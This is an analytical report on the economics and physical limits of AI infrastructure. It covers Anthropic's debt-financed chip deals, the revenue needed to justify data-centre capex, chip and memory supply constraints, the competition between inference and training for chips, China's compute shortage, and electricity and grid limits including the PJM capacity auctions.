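Broadcom helps Google make the chips, so it profits from the sale. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Tranche B lenders have no guarantee and get only what is left after the others are repaid, so they charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders.

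The data centres will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment at five sites, and developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. The loans range from $1.3 billion for Abernathy to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google protects lenders against part of their losses. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. Investors there still charge 7.75% interest, and Hutcheson thinks this is partly because construction could run late.

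These lenders were betting heavily on growth. If the chip debt carries about 6% interest on average and Anthropic repays it in five equal yearly amounts, the lease costs roughly $8.2 billion a year, nearly all of the company's annualised revenue when it announced the plan. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic brought in that much revenue in about six weeks.

Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors lent against Anthropic's future revenue before most of that revenue existed, and the company can now support far larger deals. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone intend to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. Each deal that performs well should make the next one easier to sell.

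### Guarantees, circular deals and ageing chips

Lenders took only $4.5 billion of the chip debt, or 13%, without a guarantee from Broadcom. The guarantee saved Anthropic less than $1 billion a year in interest, even if the whole loan would otherwise have cost 8.5%. The deal does not show whether investors would have lent the other $30 billion at any reasonable rate without the guarantee, which matters more than the interest savings. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would require up to $690 billion of debt, and guarantees in the same proportion would come to about $580 billion. Broadcom may be unable to guarantee that much, or lenders may doubt that it could pay. Anthropic's revenue has grown enough since the deal that it may need less help, but only later deals will show whether it does.

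The guarantees are also weakest when lenders would most need them. Anthropic would probably default only if demand for AI fell short of expectations, in which case Broadcom's chip sales and Google's cloud income would also be falling.

Critics point out that much of the money returns to the companies that invested it. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic's shares and Google held 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed over $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, and Amazon resells Claude to its cloud customers. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside the IPO, enough to cover about eight months of Anthropic's compute bill at the third-quarter rate.

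In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue and spent about $19 billion on compute, so its customers more than covered the purchases. Its deals therefore do not look like the most worrying kind, in which suppliers' money comes straight back as sales and creates the appearance of demand. They still concentrate risk, because Anthropic's commitment could account for more than a sixth of AWS's $578 billion backlog of signed orders. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose rent, resale income and the value of its Anthropic shares together.

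The collateral loses value quickly. With performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, a chip bought today should be worth about 45% of its price in two years, because new chips would then provide the same computation for that amount. With equal yearly payments, the balance on the chip loan from the Anthropic deal would fall more slowly. If all the racks arrived at once and Anthropic defaulted two years later, lenders would still be owed $21.9 billion and the racks would sell for $15.5 billion. The B lenders would lose their whole $4.5 billion and Broadcom would pay about $1.9 billion. If a market slump halved the resale price, Broadcom would owe about $9.6 billion.

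So far, used chips have done better than this. Dwarkesh reported in July that rental prices had risen more than 40% since a February low, and that Google was paying SpaceX about twice the going rate. But rents rise when computing capacity is scarce, and a default big enough to worry lenders could put more than a gigawatt of chips on the market.

### What $1 trillion of capex must earn

The revenue needed to pay back a year of capex depends mainly on how long the assets last and how much profit their owners want:

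yearly revenue = (yearly depreciation + running costs) ÷ (1 − operating margin)

Assume that 60% of the $1 trillion buys servers, which last five years, and that the rest goes into buildings and power equipment, which last ten. (Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a data centre by Epoch AI's estimate, and the lifetimes match the leases in Anthropic's deals.) Depreciation is then $120 billion a year for the servers and $40 billion for the rest. Running costs, at Epoch AI's $0.9 billion for each data centre costing $38 billion, add about $24 billion. The table also shows what happens if better chips make the servers obsolete after three years:

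| Operating margin | Servers last five years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| none (break-even before interest) | $184 billion | $264 billion |
| 20% | $230 billion | $330 billion |
| 37%, like the big clouds today | $292 billion | $419 billion |

Cloud companies therefore need roughly $290 billion of extra revenue a year from $1 trillion of capex to keep their present margins. Cloud services brought in $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of it from AI services, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). At that rate AI services bring in about $220 billion a year, so their revenue would have to more than double to pay for 2027's investment alone. The $290 billion figure is somewhat too high, because some of the capex has nothing to do with AI and some serves the hyperscalers' own products, which earn money in other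 ways.

If AI developers keep spending 55% of their revenue on compute, their customers would have to pay them about $530 billion a year to cover that $290 billion. According to Understanding AI, the research group Exponential View put industry-wide AI revenue at an annualised $345 billion in October, up 4.2-fold in a year. At that rate it would pass $530 billion in about four months. But each further year of capex adds a similar sum to the revenue required. Five successive years at $1 trillion would require cloud revenue of about $1.5 trillion a year by the fifth.

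These sums are central to the argument over whether AI investment is a bubble. In spring 2026 the evidence favoured the sceptics. *AI Capex Arms Race*, by Dubach, cited an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure, and put actual revenue at $50–100 billion. It also warned that rapidly falling AI prices could leave chips worthless before their owners had fully depreciated them. Revenue has since closed much of the gap with Cahn's figure, and chip rents have risen, whereas Dubach's warning implied that they would fall.

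Investors nevertheless became more nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing on November 19, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Yet Anthropic sold its shares above its planned price range, and they rose 17% on the first day. Both reactions make sense if investors believe in the demand for AI but doubt that every company building for it will profit.

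Anthropic needs less growth to cover its costs than to justify its valuation. Exponential View calculated that growth of 2% a month through 2030, or 27% a year, would cover its costs. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, or growth of about 44–54% a year from October's level, and the stock market now values the company even higher. Even if investors have overpaid, society could benefit from what they built. John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Mint, calls this a "useful bubble" and gives nineteenth-century railways as an example. Data centres would leave less behind than railways did, because the chips would be worth about 14% of their price after five years, though the buildings and power connections would last.

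### If investors stopped lending

The hyperscalers could keep building on a large scale without outside money. Bank of America expects their 2027 capex to exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion, which implies cash flow of about $1 trillion. If they could raise no more money from lenders or shareholders, and stopped dividends and share buybacks, they could still pay for about 86% of their planned capex. Oracle and Amazon would have to cut the most, and Microsoft almost nothing.

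The bigger effect would come afterwards, when capex could grow only as fast as cash flow, about 23% a year instead of 70%. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold. A severe shock would do more damage, because some of the cloud companies' cash comes from AI developers that themselves rely on investors.

Existing data centres would almost certainly keep running. Running one for a year costs only about 2% of what it cost to build, so even an owner who bought one cheaply out of bankruptcy would want to keep it running. Builders would probably finish many sites that already had financing, including the five for Anthropic, whose developers have raised the debt. Projects that still needed a loan would stop. Some rental contracts would also end. Either side can cancel Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with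 SpaceX at 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic could keep serving its customers, who pay several times what the compute to serve them costs, and could fund a good deal of research from the surplus. OpenAI is more exposed because its 2026 revenue will probably be about $40 billion, while it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, and only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription. It would have to cut research, limit free use or show more advertising. Both companies would find it easiest to delay their largest training runs, which bring in no money until they are finished.

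## Chips, memory and the competition between training and use

Developers can buy only as many AI chips as factories make, however much money they raise. A few companies control the main steps in making these chips, and most need years to add capacity. Developers then have to divide their chips between training new models and serving customers.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but outsource the manufacturing, chiefly to the Taiwanese company TSMC, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It coats the wafer with a chemical that reacts to light, projects a circuit pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and then etches or deposits material. For the 3-nanometre process behind the newest AI chips, it repeats this cycle about 70 times, according to Dylan Patel of the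 research firm SemiAnalysis in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. About 20 of those cycles need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for that. TSMC then cuts the finished wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. One stack of the latest type moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 13 millimetres of the chip's edge. Ordinary DRAM in the same space would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less. But a wafer holds only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM.

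In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before it ships. Server makers then install the chips in racks. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips closely enough to run one large model together.

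### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. It started from chip sales, worked out the wafers, memory and packaging that each type of chip requires, and allowed for the weeks between making a component and selling the chip. The four companies used over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch concludes that packaging and HBM, not logic dies, were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

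The shares alone do not prove scarcity, because hardly anyone else buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, and AI chip designers would use most of the supply even in a glut. But the shares do show that these companies could not get more by outbidding other industries, as they could for logic wafers, many of which went into phones. Other evidence confirms that HBM was scarce. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that the mismatch between demand and supply was the worst he had seen in 25 years. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Newer chips carry more memory, which probably explains part of the rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* dates the worst packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025.

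TSMC has since expanded packaging quickly. It could process 35,000–40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites forecasts from the research firm TrendForce of 120,000–140,000 a month by the end of 2026, with the shortfall narrowing from about 20% to 10% over the year. *〈台積電法說〉二度上調全年展望、加碼美國投資 九大重點一文看懂* (魏, 2026) reports that packaging was still very tight in July, when TSMC welcomed Intel's rival packaging as a way to finish its customers' chips.

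Memory production is harder to expand because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Patel says they started again only some months after prices had risen, and that a factory takes two years to build. In the meantime, they can fit more machines into existing buildings or divert memory from other products. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites market researcher IDC's estimate that supply agreements and firm AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026 and fall again in 2027, which frees some memory for AI.

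That source of supply is limited. A high-end phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM uses enough wafer area for only 3 or 4 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's R200 chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as the memory in 72 to 96 such phones. Phone sales are also falling less than Patel expected. In March his firm projected that they would drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, about twice the percentage fall that IDC now forecasts.

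Logic wafers, which were not a main limit in 2025, have also become scarce. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the gap between demand and supply for advanced processes as very large. Nvidia was already TSMC's biggest customer, so there was less phone chip production left to shift to AI chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC's capital spending will be $60–64 billion in 2026 and higher over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which covers the same October investor call, gives analysts' average forecast for 2027 as $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC's 2026 budget is only about 8% of what the five largest hyperscalers are spending, and part of this year's increase went on higher building and equipment costs.

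The table puts TSMC's dates for new factories beside Patel's estimates for memory and EUV machines:

| Component or machine | Main suppliers | Next large addition |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027; extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | new factories in late 2027 or 2028 |
| EUV machines | ASML | about 80 in 2027, up from 70 in 2026; slightly over 100 a year by 2030 |

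Most of the chips sold in 2027 will come from factories that already exist, though new machines and better designs can still raise those factories' output.

### Chips or electricity around 2030

Patel expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit on AI computing in 2028 or 2029. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Together, these need about 2 million EUV exposures. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

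exposures per machine = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 a year

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines and should have about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 made parts for AI, they could supply about 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

That ceiling is far above current additions, which Patel puts at 20–30 gigawatts a year, but recent growth would reach it quickly. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so the gigawatts added grow about 1.8-fold. Starting from 25 gigawatts in 2026, the industry would add 80 in 2028, 142 in 2029 and 254 in 2030. Sales would hit the ceiling in 2030 even if AI used every machine, and in 2028 or 2029 if phones, PCs and other products kept half of them. After that, with 100 new machines a year joining about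 600, the gigawatts added could grow about 17% a year. Because chips would also keep improving, new computing power would grow roughly 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now.

Chip buyers could afford more EUV machines. Three and a half cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion. But ASML would struggle to build more because it depends on thousands of suppliers, including Zeiss, whose few specialists make the mirrors that focus the light. Patel also blames caution, because suppliers at each step plan for somewhat less demand than their customers forecast. If he is right, the limit is partly a choice, and a decision to expand in 2027 could raise output in the early 2030s.

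Manufacturers might also get around the limit. Dwarkesh asked why they could not make AI chips in older 7-nanometre factories, which can work without EUV. Patel replied that more would be lost than raw arithmetic speed suggests. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, partly because they exchange data much faster, and 7-nanometre chips could not match all of those improvements. But Blackwell and Hopper use the same generation of manufacturing process, so his example also shows that design improvements can bring large gains without a newer process. Manufacturers could also stack memory cells vertically so that each exposure produces more bits, which memory makers plan to do around the end of the decade. Patel's ceiling also leaves out any increase in the speed of EUV machines.

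Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that electricity would run short before chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Dwarkesh raised two of Elon Musk's objections with Patel: makers of a key turbine part have sold out beyond 2030, and permits for hundreds of gigawatts would be hard to get. Patel thinks buyers will pay for less efficient generators instead. By his figures, doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an hour on a Hopper chip only from $1.40 to about $1.50.

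Epoch AI and Patel are partly estimating different limits. Epoch AI estimated the largest single training run, which needs its electricity at one site or a few linked ones. Patel estimates the world's total output of chips, which buyers can install wherever there is power. A shortage of American electricity could therefore hold back the largest runs while the world's total kept growing. For total computing capacity, chips look like a tighter limit than power around 2030, because many kinds of equipment can generate power but only one company makes EUV machines. Patel probably overstates how much faster data centres can be built than chip factories. He says a data centre takes less than a year and a chip factory two to three, but Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt data centres take about 2.1 years.

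### Serving users with the same chips

In 2024 most of OpenAI's compute went to neither inference nor training runs for released models, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Since then, it has become much harder to make customers wait. Using chips to serve them brings in money immediately, whereas experiments do so later, if at all. By May 2026 Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and was encouraging them to use its models at other times.

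Inference has two stages. The model first processes all of the user's input at once and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, in HBM. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's parameters and the user's cache from memory. Arithmetic speed usually limits the first stage, and memory speed the second. Operators save time by serving hundreds of users together, because the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. But the chips must still read each user's cache separately, and the cache grows with the length of the conversation. Long sessions with AI agents can fill the HBM, so operators move part of the cache to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis describes. Agents therefore increase demand for ordinary memory too.

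In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce. As a typical large model they chose Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and they required at least 35 tokens a second for each user. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time a 72-chip GB200 rack needs to serve a group of users is roughly

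time in milliseconds = the larger of (1.5 × users) and (869 + 0.5 × users)

The first expression is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. Reading 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times takes most of the 869 milliseconds. Adding users raises the rack's total output until there are about 870. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this point at about 130 users.

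Real chips fall short of their rated speeds. Emberson and Sevilla adjusted the model to fit 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. They also allowed for a common shortcut in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. The result was about 400,000 output tokens a second from each GB200 rack. For the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in these systems at the end of 2025, the total depended heavily on the length of the input:

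| Input per request | Typical use | World output, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | general questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | long agent sessions | 0.5 billion |

They expect this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google processes and by Exponential View's estimate for all providers. They also estimated demand by applying AI use per person, taken from reports about Apple and Meta, to the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily. Those engineers would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could not meet the upper figure if every request were very long.

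The comparison is rough. Emberson and Sevilla do not know how large the models behind the demand figures are, and price changes affect how much people use AI. Cheaper models reduce the need for computing power when they replace larger ones, but increase it by making new uses worthwhile. On the supply side, the benchmark runs used fewer chips than a full rack. The estimate covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing power but counts all of that share as available to customers.

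These last two points affect how soon a shortage arrives. Exponential View's total is about 5 billion tokens a second, probably including input. At eight input tokens for each output token, about 0.56 billion of those are output, and the chips could produce 36 times as many. But frontier models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6, perhaps 3.75 times as much if half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is profit, as Emberson and Sevilla guess. If developers also used only a quarter of their chips to serve customers, as Anthropic reportedly does, capacity would fall from 36 times demand to 2.4 times. Counting all the chips that the estimate omits would raise it to six times demand at most. If the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year, customers would use up the spare capacity in 10 to 20 months. That is consistent with the rise in chip rental prices during 2026, although longer requests or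 slower growth in demand would change the date.

Newer chips have helped more than the May estimate suggested. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The new measure includes memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal for long agent sessions. If inference capacity kept growing at this rate, tenfold annual growth in demand would outpace it by a factor of 2.2 a year.

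Serving customers could slow the growth of research compute even if total compute kept growing quickly. Suppose a developer uses a quarter of its compute to serve customers and quadruples its total in a year. If customers then need ten times as much compute, they take up 62.5% of the total, and the compute left for research and training only doubles. If they need six times as much, they take up 37.5%, and compute for research and training grows 3.3-fold. Developers can protect research by raising prices, limiting use or steering people to smaller models, but they would give up some of the revenue that pays for the next chips.

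### China's shortage of chips

Chinese developers face a different shortage, because the United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced chips, HBM and EUV machines. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's Ascend chips in August 2026. That is only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch researchers measured Horinger's cooling equipment in satellite images and inferred the site's power from how much heat the equipment could remove. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The substation and backup generators offered separate checks on the power estimate, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

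Horinger's computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts, about 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports for Colossus 2. Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so it gets only about 40% as much computation from each watt. China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of its abundant electricity, but it still has to make enough chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

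Another data centre in Inner Mongolia is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents and will have 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Even then, it would have only about a third of Colossus 2's present capacity.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's main obstacle for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will reduce this to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

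Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese developers buy foreign chips, legally or through smugglers, and rent computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China's access to AI compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Foreign clouds would provide 2.8 million of these, and about 65% of the total would be American-designed chips. Tighter rules on cloud rental could therefore cut this growth considerably. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the small size of that gap partly to distillation, in which developers train models on the outputs of stronger ones.

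China's position could improve in the 2030s if it learns to make its own EUV machines. Patel expects it to have working machines by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production, and at that pace China would not mass-produce advanced chips with its own EUV machines until the mid-2030s.

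## Electricity, data centres and the workers who build them

AI chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre now operating, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Most data centres are far smaller. The data centres that entered service in 2025 averaged nearly 80 megawatts, up from 25 in 2020, according to a federal figure that the University of Florida cites.

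### From empty land to a working data centre

A developer usually starts by securing land and asking the local utility for power. The utility studies how the new demand would change flows on the grid and whether it must upgrade lines or substations. Meanwhile the developer applies for building, water and air-quality permits and orders transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Transformers can take years to arrive. Crews then clear the ground and put up the buildings, and electricians and pipefitters install the cables, switchgear and cooling plant. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows about 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting the network.

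Building a data centre is quick by the standards of the power industry. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as the typical construction time, and gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years. But Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026) reports that American power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from a connection request to commercial operation. Major new transmission lines are five to ten years away, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* (2026).

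A data centre can avoid both waits if the nearby grid has room for it, so developers compete for the few places where it does. Elsewhere, a site with good land and fibre links can stall because the utility will not commit to a date. One industry figure told Utility Dive that such plans usually break down "on power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three".

### How much power the largest training runs will draw

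The best-known forecast is in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, wrote with Epoch AI. It rests on one equation:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

A longer run spreads the same computation over more days, so it needs fewer chips at once. More efficient chips do more computation with each watt. If each year compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, then the power a training run needs grows about 2.3-fold a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)). That is close to the rate EPRI measured for past training runs.

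EPRI assumed that compute would grow 4.2-fold a year to 2030, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and that efficiency would improve 33–52% a year. The higher efficiency figure includes a one-off doubling from training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take less computing to process. EPRI expected run length to grow only 10–20% a year, because many runs already last about 100 days and developers are afraid of falling behind. A run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later, with better chips and algorithms, and finished on the same day.

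EPRI drew growth rates at random from these ranges many times. In the middle 80% of the results, power for the largest training run grew 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts in 2030.

Scaling up from a single model gives a similar answer. xAI trained Grok 3 with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over perhaps 120 days, at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI has projected for 2030, would be 250 times as large. If it lasted 200 days and hardware efficiency improved at EPRI's rates for five years, it would draw about 3–5 gigawatts. Doubling the compute would raise that to roughly 6–11 gigawatts. The top of EPRI's range therefore requires faster growth in compute than this, or smaller efficiency gains.

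The equation treats its terms as independent, but they may affect each other. Developers who cannot make their runs longer might build larger clusters, as EPRI's higher figures require, or settle for less compute. EPRI also did not model whether anyone could supply the power, and it was unsure whether a 10-gigawatt run would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites.

Current building plans give some idea. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates of the power available to computing equipment:

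| Site | November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW |

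EPRI's forecast also counts cooling and other equipment, for which Epoch AI typically adds 20% at a hyperscaler's site. With that addition, Fairwater would draw about 2.7 gigawatts in mid-2028, more than EPRI expected the largest run to need that year. A site that size would have to grow 1.5-fold to reach 4 gigawatts and sixfold to reach 16. Meta has designed Hyperion for an eventual 5 gigawatts, according to Quartz. SoftBank has ordered nearly 8 gigawatts of gas equipment for one site in Ohio, though most of it will not ship until 2028 and 2029. So companies have concrete plans for the lower half of EPRI's range, though they may not devote a whole site to one training run.

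Epoch AI's summary of the forecast also projects more than 50 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United States and more than 100 worldwide in 2030. The world total already looks low, because Patel estimates that chipmakers are adding 20–30 gigawatts a year. Even if that pace never rises, it would add another 100 gigawatts within about four years.

### Why requests for power exaggerate the shortage

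By August 2026, developers had requested 1,066 gigawatts of grid connections for American data centres, equal to 83% of the capacity of all the country's utility-scale power plants. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to serving only about 28% of the requested capacity. About 12% already has a firm commitment and another 17% looks likely to get one (the figures are rounded).

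Even 28% is about 300 gigawatts, far more than data centres will probably use by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they will consume nearly 12% of American electricity that year. If total consumption stayed at its 2023 level, that would be an average of about 55 gigawatts. Data centres do not always run at full capacity, and some of the 300 gigawatts would arrive after 2030, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

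Many requests for grid connections are duplicates. A developer that wants one gigawatt but does not know which utility can deliver it soonest may apply to four of them, which adds four gigawatts to the national total. Other applicants are land brokers and shell companies that have no site or customer and hope to sell land with a grid connection attached.

Requiring financial commitments removes many speculative data-centre projects from utilities' pipelines. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, counted 18 gigawatts of highly probable data-centre demand at the end of 2025. After it began to require contracts with credit obligations and payments for unused capacity, the figure fell to about 11 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2026. Demand from projects at an earlier stage of study fell from 43 gigawatts to 25. In Ohio, a similar tariff cut one utility's pipeline from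 over 30 gigawatts to 13, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Some real projects probably dropped out too, because their owners could not afford the terms.

Analysts overstate the power shortage when they compare likely supply with demand that includes speculative requests. Morgan Stanley's forecast that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short by 2028 therefore depends on its guess about which projects will be built. Speculative requests still cause delays, because a utility's engineers have to study them while serious applicants wait. The queue of proposed power plants also includes speculative projects. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) puts that queue at 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage, more than twice the grid's installed capacity, but much of it may never be built.

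### A shortage of power plants in PJM

There is better evidence of a real shortage at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which serves 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. It bases the amount it tries to buy on its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve. In the July 2026 auction, for the year from June 2028, it was 6,831 megawatts short of its target, according to PJM (2026). The previous auction had fallen short by about 6,500 megawatts, the first time the whole region had missed the target.

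Despite missing the target, PJM still expects a 14.7% reserve. Outages are not certain, but they would be more likely than its standard of one event in ten years allows. PJM's independent market monitor told federal regulators in September that developers had cancelled or delayed 4,017 megawatts of forecast data-centre demand, 42% of the growth PJM had assumed. If PJM included all of that demand in the July auction, removing it would close more than half of the shortfall.

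The longer-term figures are harder to dismiss. Wood Mackenzie counts 78 gigawatts of committed data-centre demand in PJM, against 36 gigawatts of new generating capacity in the pipeline, adjusted for how reliably each plant runs. Even if half the demand never arrived, the rest would use up all the new capacity.

Higher prices would normally attract more power plants, but the auction hit its price cap for the third time in a row. At the capped price of $325 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, while a $38 billion gigawatt data centre costs its owner about $7 billion a year in depreciation and running costs. AI companies could therefore easily pay several times the capped price, but households, which buy from the same market, could not. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the market monitor's estimate that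 data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

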